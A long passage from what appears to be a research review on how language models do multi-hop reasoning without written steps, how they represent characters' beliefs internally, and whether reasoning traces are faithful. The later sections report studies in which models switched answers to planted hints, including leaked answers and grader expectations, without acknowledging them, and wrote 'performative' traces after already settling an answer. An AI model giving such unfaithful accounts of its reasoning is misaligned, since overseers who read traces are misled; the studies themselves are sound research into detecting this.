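Larger models can have the same problem. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports controlled training runs in which models had to follow one link in a text and then retrieve a birth year. Guessing would score 33.3%. The models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. The other models stayed within five percentage points of guessing even without background text.

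### Chains of facts without a trace

Researchers measure how many dependent steps a trained language model can do by asking it to combine facts without writing anything before answering. For example, "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" is a two-hop question because the model has to retrieve the age, 86, and then the element with that number, radon.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models taught invented facts, including GPT-4o, couldn't combine two of them without a reasoning trace, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that models also fail when the second hop lies outside the range of combinations seen in training, even if they know both facts. One possible reason is that the second fact has to be available in a later layer than the first, and learning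 it in isolation may not make it available there.

Newer models do better. Ryan Greenblatt tested them on natural facts in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (January 2026). He chose questions on which always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% and 34% correctly in its best condition, with meaningless text added after the question. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

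Gemini's scores are less certain than the others because its reasoning can't be turned off. To work around this, Greenblatt wrote the start of its answer and marked any response that contained reasoning as wrong. He acknowledges a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without showing it in the output, which would have inflated its scores.

Another of his comparisons suggests that dependence between the steps matters more than the number of facts. When asked to add two numerical facts, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. A model can retrieve both facts in parallel before adding them. When they had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, their scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%. The harder questions used a slightly different set of facts, but the main change was one more lookup that couldn't start until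 the sum had been computed.

Belief questions differ from these because the relevant facts are in the prompt. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested how much this helps DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning turned off. When the prompt contained the relevant facts under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains, all three models scored at least 94% on chains of up to three hops. At six hops, Kimi scored 29% and the other two fell to chance. When the models had to recall the facts from memory, they scored 37% to 64% at two hops and at most 12% at four or more hops, although they knew every individual fact.

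Greenblatt found a similar advantage when he gave Claude Opus 4.5 lookup tables. With the problem and tables repeated in the prompt, the model correctly answered all two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of four-hop questions.

These results suggest that current models can handle the two searches in a simple first-order question within one pass. But difficulty depends on more than the number of hops. On artificial graphs in *ImplicitHop*, the same three models could name a neighbour of a given point at least 99% of the time, but a point two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. Twelve other models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same pattern. A model that can follow three-hop chains of facts may therefore still fail a belief question that takes three steps, particularly if it has to infer from the story who noticed whom.

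Some failures without a reasoning trace have causes other than a shortage of layers. Altabaa and colleagues found that large pretrained models with reasoning turned off failed to judge reliably which of two symbols was more common in a long list, although small transformers trained on that task learned it. With reasoning on, GPT-5 solved most of the study's tasks at the longest length tested. The trace may have helped on some of them by leading the model to a method it wouldn't otherwise use.

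### Meaningless text that improves answers

A trace gives a model both extra forward passes and written intermediate results. Filler tokens provide extra computation without the written results. In 2024, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers on artificial problems that the models could solve with a row of dots before the answer but not without the dots. The dots were the same for every problem, so they couldn't record any part of the solution.

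The models needed special training to use the dots, but some newer language models benefit from filler without such training. In Greenblatt's experiments, the filler was a count from 1 to 300, placed after the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
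| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

The numbers from 1 to 300 contain no information about Tesla or radon, so the gain must come from the extra computation on those numbers or from some other effect of the longer prompt. The model computes a vector for each number at every layer. These vectors can incorporate information from the question, and attention can pass the results to later tokens.

Filler doesn't increase depth, however. Because the text is fixed in advance, the model can process all 300 numbers in parallel, and information still passes through the same number of layers. Filler lets the model do more work in parallel, perhaps looking up several candidates at once. In a real trace, later steps can build on what the model has already written. Writing out the locations can therefore let a fixed transformer track five boxes through any number of swaps, which even a very long row of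 dots can't do if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

In Greenblatt's tests, repeating the question worked about as well as adding filler. Like filler, repetition adds no new facts, but it may help for another reason. A language model processes text from left to right, so it reaches the question only after the first copy of a story. It processes the second copy with the question already in context, and could then focus on what Ben saw, for example.

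These experiments tested facts and arithmetic, not beliefs. A similar experiment on HopToM could compare a model's direct answers with its answers after filler and after a trace of the same length. A gain from filler would show that extra parallel computation helps. Any further gain from the trace would have to come from what the model writes, including intermediate results it can build on. If filler didn't help, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might not have learned to use it.

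## Belief representations inside the model

When a model answers a belief question directly, it leaves no written steps to inspect. But with open-weight models, researchers can examine activations, the vectors that pass through the layers, and change them during a run. They have used both techniques to study whether a model represents what a character believes and when it computes this.

### Reading activations and changing them

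A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as a character's belief, from activations. They run the model on many stories, save the activations at one point in the network, label each story with the right answer, and fit a formula such as

*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the saved vector, *w* and *b* are the numbers that training adjusts, and σ converts the weighted sum into a probability. If the probe predicts the property correctly for new stories, the activations contain enough information to recover it.

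The model does not necessarily use the information a probe can detect. For example, a probe could probably detect whether the cake story mentions a window even when the question is about who left first. A probe with thousands of adjustable weights may also pick up accidental patterns in its training stories.

Activation patching tests whether information in a model's activations affects its answer. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy activations from one run into the same place in the other, and let that run continue. If the answer changes as they predicted, the copied activations carried something the model uses. Steering is a related method in which researchers shift the activations in a chosen direction instead of copying them from another run.

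### Noor's belief and the true state

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used probes to look for beliefs on BigToM, the benchmark that includes the story of Noor and the swapped milk. They followed each story with a statement, which in Noor's case was about what the pitcher contains, and saved the activations of every attention head at the statement's last token. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between tokens.

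| Story | Statement | True according to Noor | True in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | almond milk | yes | yes |
| Noor sees the swap | oat milk | no | no |
| Noor misses the swap | almond milk | no | yes |
| Noor misses the swap | oat milk | yes | no |

In Mistral-7B-Instruct, probes on many attention heads could predict whether the statement was true. On most heads, probes did no better than chance at predicting whether Noor believed it, but on a group of heads in the middle layers their accuracy exceeded 80%. Probes on some heads could predict both properties at once.

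A probe that only adds up two separate facts, whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap, can get at most three of the four cases right. An accuracy above 80% therefore suggests that the model had already combined the two facts by that point.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether this information affected the models' answers by steering the heads whose probes were most accurate. The table shows the percentage of belief questions answered correctly. "Both" is the percentage of scenarios in which a model answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions correctly.

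| Direction of steering | Mistral-7B: true, false, both | DeepSeek-7B: true, false, both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95, 33, 31 | 73, 47, 37 |
| Random | 97, 33, 32 | 72, 49, 40 |
| Character believes it | 96, 30, 29 | 73, 50, 42 |
| Not true in fact | 84, 49, 41 | 65, 46, 44 |
| Character believes it and it is not true | 85, 66, 58 | 63, 74, 38 |

Steering towards "character believes it" made little difference, although the probes could detect that property. A direction that lets a probe detect a belief therefore doesn't necessarily control the answer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about reality may have masked the belief signal.

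Steering with the combined direction in the last row almost doubled how often Mistral got both versions right. DeepSeek's false-belief score rose by 27 points, but its score for getting both versions right rose by only one, so steering mainly made it more inclined to treat characters as mistaken. Step-by-step prompts had a similar effect on GPT-4o's answers to the reworded ToMi.

The combined direction generalized beyond the belief questions it came from. When Zhu and colleagues applied it to questions about what the character would do next, Mistral's false-belief score rose from 30% to 40% and DeepSeek's from 48% to 57%.

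*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) later extended the probes to 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families. Probes could usually read the true state from the earliest layers but the character's belief only from intermediate ones. Probe accuracy was higher in larger models, and fine-tuning raised it, especially in small ones. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels performed at chance, so the accuracy of the probes trained on the correct labels wasn't due only to their large number of weights.

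The researchers then altered the prompts without changing the story's meaning. They specified that the statement was about the end of the story, spelled out the character's initial belief, or added either ten random tokens or an unrelated belief statement. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models*, the model's representation of the true state remained fairly stable, but its representation of the character's belief was sensitive even to changes that shouldn't matter. So the fragility that Ullman found in models' answers also appears in their activations.

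### Looking up what is in the cup

Probes show that a belief can be read at a certain point, but not how the model arrived at it. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the process from story to answer, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is asked what one of them believes a container holds, and should answer "unknown" if that person couldn't have seen it being filled.

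The model labels each character, container and drink by its order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each labeled as the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee as the second. The model then copies the labels of Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", which links the drink to its person and container.

When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the last token before the answer. Attention compares them with the labels stored at each drink and finds a match at "coffee". The model first retrieves only the drink's own label, number two, then uses that label to find the drink again and retrieve the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these searches a lookback.

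| Layers | Token | Information there |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Character and container | Their order labels |
| 33–38 | Drink | Labels of the character, container and drink |
| 34–52 | Last token | Label of the right drink |
| After 56 | Last token | The drink itself |

In one patching experiment, the researchers distinguished the label from the word. In the original story, the answer to the question about Carla and the cup is coffee. In a second story, Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea, and Bob then fills the bottle with a different drink, so the answer to the same question is tea.

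They copied the last token's activations from the tea story into the model's run on the original story. If the activations contain the word, the answer should change from coffee to tea. If they contain only the label "number one", the model should look up drink number one in the original story and answer beer. Beer is wrong for both stories and doesn't appear in the tea story, so the copied activations couldn't have supplied the word.

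When the researchers copied activations from any layer between 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer". When they copied activations from layers after 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. The model therefore seems to find the word between layers 52 and 56.

### Who can see whom

Prakash and colleagues also added sentences stating who could observe whom. If Bob can observe Carla, he knows that the cup contains coffee. If he can't, the right answer to a question about his belief is "unknown". To find where this information takes effect, they copied activations from a story in which Bob can observe Carla into one in which he can't.

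Copying only the activations of the sentences about visibility changed the answer when done between layers 10 and 23. Copying only those of the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, neither was enough alone, but copying both together worked. A further lookback would produce this pattern, since the label stored at the sentence has to match the one at the question. The researchers couldn't establish exactly what this lookback retrieves, but suspect that it is the order label of the person being observed.

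Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct use the same mechanism, but the evidence covers a narrow set of stories. The main experiments used 80 pairs that the model already answered correctly, so they explain how it succeeds but not why it fails. The visibility sentences also state outright who can see what, which a model would have to infer from people coming and going in the Sally-Anne story.

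The stories are also limited because nobody in them has a false belief. Each container is filled once and its contents never change, so a character either knows what is inside or doesn't. The model never has to choose between an old event that Bob saw and a newer one that he missed.

The stories in BigToM include false beliefs, and Prakash and colleagues found preliminary evidence of the same mechanism there. In Llama-3-70B, the label was at the last token in layers 33 to 51, and the answer appeared after layer 59. But the model encoded the information in different activation directions from those it used for the drinks. It may therefore use the same method in both settings without storing beliefs in a single place.

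The visibility stories also became much harder with a third character. With three characters, three containers and three drinks, all three models could still answer when no character observed another, but none consistently solved the version with visibility sentences.

### One colour for Anna and another for the world

A model that reads "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red" could store blue with a tag marking it as Anna's belief, or it could store both colours untagged and use the question to select which one to report. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) tested these possibilities on models with about 7 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 families.

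A trained search found a small part of the activations that controls which colour the model reports. Copying that part from a story about a different colour changed the model's answer about what Anna, a character in the story, believes. The copying had 89% to 95% as much effect on answers about reality, so this part doesn't seem to mark the colour as a belief.

Another part, at the question, determined whose view the model reported. When the researchers copied it from a question about reality into a question about Anna's belief, the model's answer switched from blue to red. Red was the real colour in the story it was answering about, not the colour in the story the part was copied from. This part therefore encodes which view to report, but not the colour.

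A search like this can find a part of the activations that changes the answer when altered but that the model doesn't normally use. Steele and colleagues therefore also ran the model normally with the part that selects a view removed, and report that the model relies on it. Their stories come from only a few templates, and the base models needed worked examples in the prompt to answer both kinds of question reliably.

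### Why nested questions go wrong

When Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B answered HopToM questions incorrectly, they often gave the correct answer to a shallower question. This was true of 75% of Gemma's wrong answers at fourth order. To find out where these answers came from, You and colleagues blocked the question and answer tokens from attending to one paragraph at a time and measured how much less likely the model's original answer became.

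The table gives the average drop in log-probability, measured in nats. A drop of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7, and a drop of 12 divides it by more than 160,000.

| Model's answer | Hidden text | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Paragraph that settles the full question | 16.7 | 12.1 |
| Correct | A paragraph that settles only a shallower question | 0.5 | 0.2 |
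| Answer to a shallower question | Paragraph that settles the shallower question | 12.6 | 11.2 |
| Answer to a shallower question | Paragraph that settles the full question | 0.01 | 0.13 |

Correct answers depended heavily on the paragraph containing the deciding event. When a model answered a shallower question instead, that paragraph had almost no effect, and the answer depended on the paragraph that supported the shallower answer. This supporting paragraph had the largest effect of any in 81% of these errors for Gemma and 90% for Qwen3.

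In the cake story, a comparable error would be to answer "the fridge" when asked where Ben thinks Anna thinks the cake is. The model would have remembered the tin but looked up the wrong event, using the sentence in which Ben moves the cake instead of the earlier one in which both of them see it in the tin. In the experiment, most errors on second-order questions gave the inner person's own belief, which in this example is Anna's.

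The researchers also patched activations between pairs of third-order questions that differed in one name. Information about the changed name went directly to the last token instead of passing through the other names, and this happened at similar layers whether the name came first, second or third in the question. If the model had worked out one person's view and then the next person's view within it, one might expect the names to affect one another more. You et al. caution that the result doesn't rule out intermediate nested beliefs.

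The correct answers in this analysis come disproportionately from easy questions, including those with shortcuts, so the experiment explains errors better than it explains how a model would succeed on a truly nested question.

The models relied less on the deciding paragraph when they were given answer options. With seven options, hiding that paragraph lowered the log-probability of a correct answer by 9.0 nats for Gemma and 4.0 for Qwen3, much less than with open-ended questions. On fifth-order questions, the drop for Qwen3 was about one nat, which suggests that it often got the right answer by eliminating the other options.

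When the models wrote HopTrace records and a program answered from them, accuracy on the questions without shortcuts rose from about 10% to 58% for Gemma and 31% for Qwen3. About half of the records depended on only one paragraph, so the models mostly had to interpret one part of the story at a time. The program did the search, which the models often got wrong when answering directly.

### Completing a sentence about David

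Researchers can also test a model's expectations without asking it a question. In one passage, David stores wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. The passage ends "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers compare the probabilities of the two locations as the next word:

log odds = log *p*(garage) − log *p*(fridge)

A positive value means that the model favours the garage, which is the right answer if David missed the move. In the matching version he sees the move, so the value should be negative.

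In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models on 192 such passages. Most of the models were far smaller than current commercial ones. In 14 of them, the log odds depended significantly on whether the character had seen the move. The most accurate versions of OLMo 2 13B favoured the correct location 74.5% of the time, compared with an average of 56.4% for all the models and about 82.7% for people. A model can be sensitive to what David saw and still score close to 50% if it strongly favours one location in both versions of a passage.

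Larger models did better, with a tenfold increase in size adding about eight percentage points. But part of what looks like belief tracking was a response to the word "thinks", which seems to suggest that the person may be wrong. Both people and models were more likely to choose the old location when the passage ended with "David thinks the wine is in the" than when it described him going to get the wine.

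Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, ran the same test on versions of the OLMo 2 and Pythia models saved during training. Only the two larger OLMo models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, rose above chance on the belief passages, and only late in pretraining. The Pythia models, which were trained on at most about a tenth as much text, remained at chance regardless of size.

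OLMo 2 13B generally learned facts about the scene, such as where the object was at the start and end, before it learned to complete the belief passages. This order is expected if tracking the scene helps a model track beliefs. But late in the first stage of pretraining, OLMo's accuracy suddenly fell on passages in which the character had seen the move and the last sentence used "thinks", apparently because it had begun to rely too much on that word.

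Its other answers were hard to reconcile. Marta always knows the wine is in the fridge because she moved it there, but when the passage ended with a statement of where Marta thinks it is, the model favoured the garage. It was more likely to do this when David had missed the move. The model could usually say who moved the wine to the fridge, but when asked who had put it in the garage, it tended to name Marta instead of David.

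### Stored events and standing beliefs

These results are compatible with two accounts of how a model tracks beliefs. In the first, the model keeps a record of each person's beliefs and updates it throughout the story. By the end of the cake story, the record would show that Ben thinks the cake is in the fridge, and perhaps that he thinks Anna thinks it is in the tin. In the second, the model stores events with labels that make them easy to find, and works out a belief only when a question requires it.

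A model that reads from left to right must do some of the work when it reaches the question, because the question specifies whose belief to report. Prakash and colleagues suggest that this is why lookbacks are useful. Preparing every possible answer in advance would also take a lot of computation. In a story with five people, there are five first-order beliefs about an object's location, 20 second-order ones, 80 third-order ones and 320 fourth-order ones, even if no name appears twice in a row. A model could still keep an updated record of the first-order beliefs and compute the rest when asked.

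Most of the evidence suggests that models store the events of a story and work out beliefs when the question is asked. In the stories about drinks, the model attaches labels to each drink and uses them only when the question specifies a person and a container. The models that Steele and colleagues studied choose between belief and reality at the question, rather than marking a stored colour as someone's belief. In HopToM, a correct answer depends on the question having access to the original paragraph. If the model had already recorded the belief at a later point in the story, hiding that paragraph should have affected the answer less.

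Inconsistent answers also suggest that a model may work out a belief only when asked about it. If OLMo 2 13B had a standing record of what Marta knows, David's ignorance shouldn't have affected it. In SimpleToM, models could say that Mary didn't know about the mouldy chips but often predicted that she would report them, possibly because a question about her behaviour didn't prompt them to work out what she knew.

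Several findings also make a reasonable case for standing beliefs. Probes can read a character's belief separately from the truth, and *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports similar results for models that process images as well as text. The direction Zhu and colleagues found for belief questions also affected predictions about behaviour. Steele and colleagues found that beliefs stated outright and beliefs inferred from what someone saw share much of their representation. In base models, the part that controlled one kind had 74% to 97% as much effect on the other. These results suggest that models have a general way to represent a belief, which would be surprising if they only matched words in the question to words in the story.

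But a general format doesn't show that the model represented Noor's belief before anyone asked about it. Zhu and colleagues' probes read activations at the end of a statement about the pitcher, so the model could have compared the statement with Noor's view only at that point. To show that the model already represented the belief, researchers would have to read it from the model's activations during the story, before any question or statement appears. They would then have to change that representation and check that answers about what Noor thinks, what she will do and what would surprise her all change accordingly.

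The experiments that favour stored events also have gaps. In the stories about drinks, nobody's belief needs updating, and the sentences about who can see whom come after the events, so a model has little opportunity to keep a running record. In HopToM, a model might keep a record that only points to the right paragraph, and hiding that paragraph would still remove the word the model needs. Researchers also can't run these experiments on closed models such as GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, which might keep more elaborate records.

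A model that works out beliefs on demand can still track them systematically, as Prakash and colleagues argue it does in their stories. The main difference from keeping a standing record is how strongly one correct answer suggests that others will be correct. With a standing record, answers about Ben's belief and his next action would draw on the same information, but a model that works out each answer separately can correctly report where Ben thinks the cake is and still predict that he will look somewhere else.

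## Whether a reasoning trace shows how the answer was reached

Outside researchers can't examine the activations of closed models, so a reasoning trace is often their most direct evidence of how such a model reached its answer. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers that build on reasoning traces (244 of 1,000) also treat them as a way to interpret the model. This works only to the extent that traces are faithful, meaning they reflect what produced the answer.

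Calling a reasoning trace faithful combines three claims that can be true or false separately. Suppose a model is asked where Ben thinks Anna thinks the cake is. It writes that Ben doesn't know Anna looked through the window, then answers "the tin". The first claim is that the model would have answered differently without the trace. The second is that it chose the tin for the reason the trace gives, and not, say, because the story mentions the tin first. The third is that nothing the trace leaves out, such as the order of the answer options, had much influence on the answer.

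A model might need its trace only because the word "tin" appears in it, in which case the stated reason would be false. Or the stated reason might be real but explain only part of the answer. No experiment tests all three claims, and most experiments use exam questions and mathematics.

### Planted hints

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues developed a test of whether models name the real causes of their answers. They added a biasing feature to the prompt, such as worked examples whose correct options followed a pattern. The models changed their answers to fit the pattern but gave other reasons in their traces. The online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that this result rules out the simplest account of a reasoning trace, in which the question affects the answer only through what the model writes.

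Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models this way in 2025, using six kinds of hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young then ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models.

The test used 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option. If the model switched to that option, Young counted the hint as having influenced it and checked whether the model acknowledged the hint in its trace.

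Young checked the traces in two ways. In one, a program searched for phrases such as "professor said", and a panel of three language models judged only the traces without a match. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 applied a stricter standard to every trace, judging whether the reasoning depended on the hint rather than just mentioning it. The table shows the percentage of influenced traces that passed each check.

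| Model | Claude as judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 98.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.6 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 94.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9 | 94.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1 | 91.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9 | 80.2 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8 | 75.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0 | 71.9 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9 | 67.4 |
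| QwQ-32B | 56.3 | 66.5 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 37.1 |

The choice of judge affects the ranking as well as the rates. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh with Claude as the judge and first with the phrase search. The kind of hint has just as large an effect.

| What the hint tells the model | Influenced cases | Claude as judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
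| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The question's metadata gives this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

Models almost always mentioned the professor, but Claude classified only about half of the traces as relying on the professor's opinion. If a model wrote that the professor favours option B and then built a separate argument for B, the phrase search would count the trace as faithful, but Claude might not.

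Claude may also have missed some acknowledgements. It received the same instructions as the panel, which saw only the first 4,000 characters of each trace, so it may have seen the same excerpt. Qwen3.5-27B's median trace was roughly three times that long.

The low rate for the earlier-conversation hint may be partly due to chance. The sixth kind of hint only reordered the options, and models still switched to the target in 186 of about 6,000 runs. Some switches like these would happen with any hint, because models don't always give the same answer to a hard question. If 186 of the 650 switches in the first row were accidental, more than a quarter of those traces had no influence to acknowledge.

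DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate was 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Chen and colleagues' test. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A single faithfulness rate therefore means little without knowing which hints were used and how the responses were judged. The hint's effect on the answer also matters. In another study that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones, perhaps because a hint that agrees with the model's own reasoning leaves little to explain.

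Visible answers reveal much less than traces do. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched both for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of influenced cases, such words appeared in the trace but not in the answer, while the reverse happened in only 0.5%. GPT-OSS-120B used none of these words in 819 answers. The search probably exaggerates the gap, since traces are much longer and the search terms include common words such as "source" and "evaluation".

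### Cutting and rewriting the trace

Hint experiments test whether a model names a cause of its answer, but not whether it needs its trace to reach that answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the latter in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by editing the traces of a 175-billion-parameter chat model. In one experiment, they cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer each time. In another, they had a language model insert a mistake into one sentence, then let the chat model continue from there.

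In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The task is to find the percentage of the population with at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures and answered 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its trace, it calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%. It followed the altered trace even though the correct figure was still in the question.

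The table shows results for five of the eight benchmarks. The last two columns show roughly what proportion of answers changed, averaged over every place where the researchers cut or altered a trace.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without trace, % | Accuracy with trace, % | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
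| MMLU (exam questions) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On ARC Easy, the model nearly always gave the same answer whatever happened to its trace. On AQuA, it often needed the trace to reach its answer. On LogiQA, traces changed many answers but hardly raised accuracy, so a model can need a trace without benefiting much from it.

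Lanham and colleagues also had a language model reword the traces without seeing the questions. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the chat model was probably not relying on information hidden in its exact wording. Replacing the trace with dots did not improve accuracy over answering without a trace, although some newer models do benefit from filler.

Larger models often depended less on their traces. In a family of models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, the 13-billion version changed its answer most often on six of the eight benchmarks. On addition problems, traces mattered less when the sums were easier or the model was larger. The title of *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* suggests that a low score on this measure may only mean that the model can already answer correctly without help, so large models don't necessarily give a less accurate account of their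 reasoning.

### Harder problems

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied the effect of difficulty in more detail. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its trace, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The table shows the percentage of these questions that the model then got wrong, with its original percentage accuracy on the benchmark in brackets.

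| Model | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU (exam questions) | BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 (86.5) | 22.3 (74.8) | 40.9 (57.9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 (55.3) | 62.8 (40.8) | 65.5 (40.1) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1 (38.5) | 2.7 (52.4) | 16.8 (20.2) |

The errors Jia and Mu introduced were more likely to lead Gemma and Llama to wrong answers on the benchmarks the models found harder. But Jia and Mu had at first altered numbers in the school maths problems and inserted false statements elsewhere, so the benchmarks also differed in the kind of error. They therefore tested both kinds on school maths and on harder, multistep arithmetic. Altered numbers led Gemma to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school maths and 64.5% of the time on multistep arithmetic. For false statements, the rates were 6.5% and 18.6%.

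A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model followed the inserted error, since its solution to a hard problem may have been fragile anyway. But words from the inserted error reappeared more often in continuations that ended in a wrong answer, which suggests the model had used them. The figures for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high. Two people checked a random sample of Gemma's continuations and found that the error had spread to the answer in 24% of cases for this benchmark, compared with 44% by the automatic labels. They found 15% for MMLU and none for school maths, so the order of the benchmarks stayed the same.

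R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only reasoning model of the three, usually recovered from the errors. This does not show that it depends less on its trace, because a model that writes "wait, the problem says 3, not 7" is responding to the altered step. Other recoveries include no visible correction, and the two kinds are hard to count separately. The share of continuations counted as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how Jia and Mu worded the instructions to the language model that classified the recoveries.

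None of the three models has more than nine billion parameters, so the exact rates may not apply to larger ones. The general pattern agrees with Lanham and colleagues' results on addition, and in both cases the result depends on how hard the problem is for the particular model. These experiments show that a model's answer can depend on what it has written, but not that the written text describes the computation that produced each step.

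### Answers that are predictable early on

Researchers can also follow a trace without editing it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from unfinished traces. They trained a probe on the activations of all the tokens so far. They stopped the trace and forced the model to answer. They also had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and report which answer the model had settled on, if any.

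On MMLU, where most questions depend on recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning of the trace, well before Gemini could identify an answer from the text. On GPQA Diamond, whose questions take several steps to answer, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe and Gemini improved. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond, compared with 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS-120B.

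In one MMLU question, DeepSeek-R1 had to explain the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence in option B was above 90% before the trace began. The model nevertheless wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

But a model can still change its answer after a probe has predicted it with high confidence. In another question, about the output of a line of Python code, the probe's confidence in option B rose to 90% before the model noticed that the question specified Python 3, where the syntax is different, and changed its answer. If a model checks its first guess and usually confirms it, its answers will be predictable, but the check still matters when the guess is wrong. The gap between the probe and Gemini shows only that the model didn't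 state which answer it favoured, and the reasons it gave could still be its real ones.

Moments when the model appears to change its mind are some evidence of real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above throughout. In these traces, 2.0% of the steps were reconsiderations, sudden realisations or backtracking, compared with 4.5% in the others. However, these steps didn't consistently come just before or after a change in the probe's prediction, so a reader can't use them to locate where a model changed its answer.

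Before a model writes its trace, its activations can also indicate whether it will use a hint. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) summarises a 2026 study by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which a probe applied to the activations before the first word of the trace was as good at predicting whether the model would use a planted hint as a language model that read the whole trace. A probe applied after the trace did better than the language model. The activations therefore contain some information about the hint's influence that reading the trace misses.

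### Which steps change the outcome

Even when a model needs its trace as a whole, readers may misjudge which parts of it matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of individual steps in solutions to maths problems. They made the model continue many times from just before a step and from just after it, typically 50 times each, and calculated

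*A* = *Q* − *V*

where *V* is the proportion of continuations from before the step that reach the original answer, and *Q* is the proportion from after it.

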